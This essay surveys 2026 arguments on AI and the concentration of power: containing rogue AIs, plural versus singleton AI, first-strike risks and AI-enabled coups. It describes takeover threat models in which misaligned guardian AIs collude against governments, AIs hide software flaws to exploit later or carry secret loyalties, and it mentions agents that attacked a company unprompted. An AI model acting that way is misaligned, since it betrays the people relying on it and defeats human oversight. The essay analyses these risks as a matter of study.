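*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) compares this to police needing cars to catch criminals who have cars. AI can already find so many flaws in important software that developers need AI to find and patch them in time. Cotra expects the same elsewhere, with AI auditors catching AI fraud, AI filters blocking AI propaganda, and perhaps police drones stopping assassins' drones.

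Loyal AIs with 99% of the world's resources would have many ways to contain rogue AIs with 1%. They could patch software before an attack, inspect data centres, and refuse to sell the rogues chips or electricity. In a contest of spending alone, the rogues would lose as long as defending against each dollar of attack cost less than $99.

Some weapons might cost more to defend against than to build and use. If a dollar spent on a pathogen takes $1,000 of vaccines and air filters to counter, rogues with 1% of the resources can overwhelm everyone else. Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* cites an analysis by Eli Tyre of when containment would fail. The decisive weapons would have to favour either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and someone would have to be able to develop and use them cheaply or secretly. Tyre finds both conditions quite plausible, partly because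 attackers can choose the weapon that suits them best.

Containment would also fail if the AIs guarding against a rogue AI were much weaker than it. Cotra points out that a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability once AI does most AI research. People might have to rely on Anthropic's Claude for protection against Claude itself if it were far more capable than any other AI.

The AIs meant to contain rogue AIs might be misaligned themselves. Developers train their AIs in broadly similar ways, so the systems that run the American and Chinese militaries could both be misaligned. Cotra thinks they might then work together against both governments, even if they had different goals. The argument for containment therefore depends on most of the powerful AIs being loyal, which is much harder to satisfy than having one or two aligned AIs, as variety might provide.

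Keeping several companies evenly matched would help with the second problem but make the third worse, because a close race leaves each company less time to work on alignment. Cotra also doubts that anyone could arrange it precisely, and proposes two other rules. Companies would have to offer for sale any model they use internally, so that nobody had a secret army of better AIs. They would also have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls to stop a chief executive from secretly retraining them. Outside inspectors would need to check compliance with both rules.

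### Naam's case for spreading AI widely

Ramez Naam thinks the real danger is having too few people in control of AI. *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam, 2026) contrasts two worlds. In the "Singleton" world, safety depends on one superintelligence being designed perfectly by trustworthy people who got there first. In the "Plural" world, almost everyone has access to powerful AI, and safety comes from resilience and from people checking one another.

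Naam argues mainly from history that plural societies have lasted and done the most for their members' freedom and welfare, while concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. Naam accepts that widespread AI would bring accidents and malicious use, but argues that the printing press and the internet did too, and that both improved life overall. Naam thinks fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, so anyone who wants to restrict access has the burden of proof.

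In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, a November interview, Naam (2026) adds that wide access to AI lets defenders secure their own systems. He argues that several competing laboratories are much less risky than one, and that open-weight models make a monopoly even harder to achieve. The interviewers report his view that customers can switch between language models with almost no difficulty, unlike operating systems, so no company need end up with the whole market. Naam would also like developers to check their AIs using other developers' AIs. His distrust of central control comes partly from his family's experience of dictatorship in Egypt, which they left for the United States when he was three.

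Much of this assumes that AIs obey their users. Spreading AI among a billion people spreads power among them only if each person's AI does what that person asks. Otherwise it spreads power among the AIs. A hospital that uses AI to secure its network is safer if the AI reports the flaws it finds, but in serious danger if the AI hides some to exploit later. The comparison with earlier technologies relies on the same assumption, because a technology like the printing press has no goals that could conflict with its user's.

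Other parts of the case don't depend on AIs being obedient. Rival developers might catch a deceptive model that its own developer missed, though somebody's AI still has to report what it finds, and none of the OpenAI agents did so in July 2026. A monopoly over AI would be dangerous whether or not the AI was aligned. Naam's warning that the remedies for misuse could lead to tyranny is also about people, and it applies to any scheme for monitoring everybody's computers.

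It was easier to object that the argument is only a thought experiment before about 700 agents attacked a company without anyone telling them to. The agents were far from threatening human survival, so the incident doesn't settle the matter, but the burden of proof now looks more evenly shared.

Power might also be concentrated even if everyone had a choice of models. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. By that standard, a free choice of models would give people little power if a few companies owned most of the computers. People can download an open-weight model for free, but they might still have to rent the machines to run a superintelligent one, and the owners could refuse to rent them out.

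Rod Deyo, a reader of Naam's July post, expected many AI models but saw no reason to think that diversity was good in itself. He asked readers to imagine a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. That condition leaves out Deyo's case, in which an AI attacks only because a person tells it to.

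### One order to attack

Herd thinks disaster could follow even if alignment works in the sense that AIs follow orders. Herd expects alignment to work in that sense, partly because obedience is probably easier to build than good values and partly because the people who run AI projects like power.

The first group with such an AI could try to stop everyone else from building one. If takeoff is fairly slow, its AI would have to break into rival projects and then monitor the world for new ones, which might fail or start a nuclear war. The group might also be too afraid to go through with it. If it failed or held back, more and more groups would have AIs that could improve themselves, until somebody told theirs to hide, build factories that copy themselves, and strike before anyone else did. The factories could be underground or, if necessary, far from Earth.

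Herd describes a world where many people control superintelligent AIs as a prisoner's dilemma. The number of players keeps growing, and they play only once because the victims of an attack won't survive to retaliate. Whoever attacks first probably wins, so decent people who hope for peace lose to the most vicious person with a superintelligence. The result is extinction or a permanent dystopia.

The risk of an attack depends heavily on how many people or groups control a superintelligence. Suppose each has an independent 0.1% chance per year of ordering one. With five of them, the chance that at least one does so within fifty years is about 22%. With a thousand, it is about 63% in the first year. Herd thinks humanity could survive, though not indefinitely, with a handful of superintelligences under a few governments, as it has so far survived with nine nuclear powers.

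More players also make an attack less likely to succeed, since the attacker has to beat all of them. Herd replies that an attacker who hides can outgrow everyone else before attacking. Suppose a hidden AI starts with 0.01% of the world's industry and doubles it every month, while everyone else's doubles every year. It would overtake the rest of the world combined in about fourteen and a half months. If it could grow only as fast as the others, its share would stay at 0.01%.

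Herd doesn't show that a hidden AI would grow faster. It couldn't buy chips or hire contractors openly, and others might notice the heat from its factories. But it wouldn't need planning permission or have to care about rivers and farmland, and the other AIs might be growing slowly because their owners wanted a pleasant world to live in. An attack might also need far less than half of the world's industry. Naam's world looks stable if monitoring is good and defences are cheap, but suicidal if one secret factory can beat everyone. Either could be the case even if every AI were perfectly obedient.

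Most of the remedies Herd considers would do away with a world of many superintelligent AIs. Loosely cooperating AIs might watch everybody, perhaps with encryption that preserved some privacy. Herd mainly hopes that the first people to talk to a superhuman AI will understand the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium, use their AI to enforce it, and share the benefits widely. They would then build a superintelligence with good values of its own and let it take charge. After discussion with readers, Herd came to think the first groups would probably try to stop the others, even if doing so was risky. That might prevent a war of all against all, but it would leave those groups with nearly everything.

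### When loyal AIs serve very few people

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post from the research organisation Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AIs reliably do what the people controlling them intend. It combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and the ranges are wide.

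Most of this risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and the elected leader of a democracy allying with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

Power is unequal today, but far less concentrated than this. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that the three richest men have around $1 trillion between them and that almost six billion people live without free and fair elections. Yet no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%.

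Reliable AI could make extreme concentration of power easier. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three dangers: AI workforces loyal only to an institution's leaders, AIs with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people having exclusive access to AI that could help them seize power. In a summary on LessWrong, Davidson and colleagues compare such a coup with an AI takeover. In both cases a superhuman AI seizes power, and the only difference is whether it does so for itself or for a small group.

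Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, explains that a general good enough to win wars is also good enough to lead a coup, so dictators tend to appoint loyal but mediocre people and govern badly as a result. Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier argue that dictators could use AI to watch their subordinates more closely or to replace them. Gunitsky also retells a Stanisław Lem fable about a king who merges with his own capital so that nobody is left to betray him, but whose dreams then plot against him. With unaligned AI, a dictator might well end up like that king. Solving alignment would give the dictator capable subordinates that don't betray him, which would remove a protection that everyone else has relied on.

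Having many AIs wouldn't necessarily prevent this. If ten superintelligences each obeyed a different national leader, the world would be multipolar by any usual definition, but ten people would control the future. The leaders might keep each other in check for centuries while their citizens had no more say than under a single ruler.

Forethought's work doesn't clearly favour either a government-led or a company-led AI project. *AGI and World Government* weakly favours a government-led project if the first project might grow into a world government. A private company's AI would by default be loyal to its chief executive or board, and nobody designed or tested corporate rules for governing a country. But if nonplus is right that heads of government are involved in most of the risk, moving the project into government would help only if courts, legislatures and officials kept some control over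 how the leader used it. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend setting rules for legitimate uses of AI, enforcing them with technical measures, and giving several parties the power to block a coup.

### How many people should share power

If 25 people are too few and a thousand rival owners might destroy the world, there may be a best number of powerholders. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates it at 10,000 to a million, assuming that they differ as much as people picked at random. This estimate is for achieving the best possible future, which is a much higher standard than survival.

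One of its models divides powerholders into three types. A few, whom Forethought calls bodhisattvas, want to use as much of the universe as possible for what is really good. A few rivals want the same distant galaxies for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves. Everybody else is easygoing and mostly wants a pleasant life near home. If space goes to auction, the easygoing majority bids for the Milky Way and the other two groups split the rest cheaply. The value of the future is the bodhisattvas' share of that remainder:

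B / (B + R)

Here B and R are the numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals. If each type makes up one person in 10,000, a group of 25 almost certainly contains neither, and the distant galaxies go to waste. A large group will contain some of both, and the average result levels off at half the possible value.

Forethought then adds destroyers, each of whom would ruin everything if they could. The table uses one destroyer per million people as an example.

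| People sharing power | Average value, no destroyers | Average value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 25 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 million | 50% | 18% |
| 8 billion | 50% | 0% |

The right-hand column is Herd's argument in another form. Naam's world of billions of users offers no safety if one person can destroy everything, but is as safe as any other if nobody can. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that a single person could do this, because the others would probably anticipate it.

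Larger groups can also fund things that everyone values a little. Suppose each person values a unit of resources spent on other people's happiness at a thousandth of a unit spent on their own project. Nobody would give anything alone. But if 2,000 people agree to give one unit each, everyone gives up one unit and gains the equivalent of two. With 500 people, each would give up one unit and gain only half, so the deal would fail. Forethought guesses that people value such shared goods anywhere from a millionth as much as their own projects to nearly as much, so this benefit keeps growing until about a million people share power.

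Disagreement may also improve people's values. A lone dictator can keep only flatterers around, human or AI, and never hear a serious objection. Most of this benefit comes from having ten to a hundred powerholders instead of one, provided they talk to each other. A larger group, of up to about 10,000, might be needed to ensure that someone in it is willing to search for rare moral insights.

All of these figures depend heavily on guesses. Forethought's estimates of how common bodhisattvas are range from one person in four to one in a million. Members of a group that seizes power would also be much more alike than people picked at random, since they might all come from one laboratory or one president's staff. A group of 25 plotters may therefore have the moral variety of two or three people. The models also leave out fairness and the likelihood that people who seize power are worse than average.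 For these reasons, Forethought thinks the best number is probably higher than its models' results, and considers coups by small groups a more urgent danger than rising inequality among millions of owners.

A wider group of powerholders would still have to deal with its destructive members. Forethought suggests that the others could refuse to let a suspect leave the solar system until the suspect made commitments they could verify.
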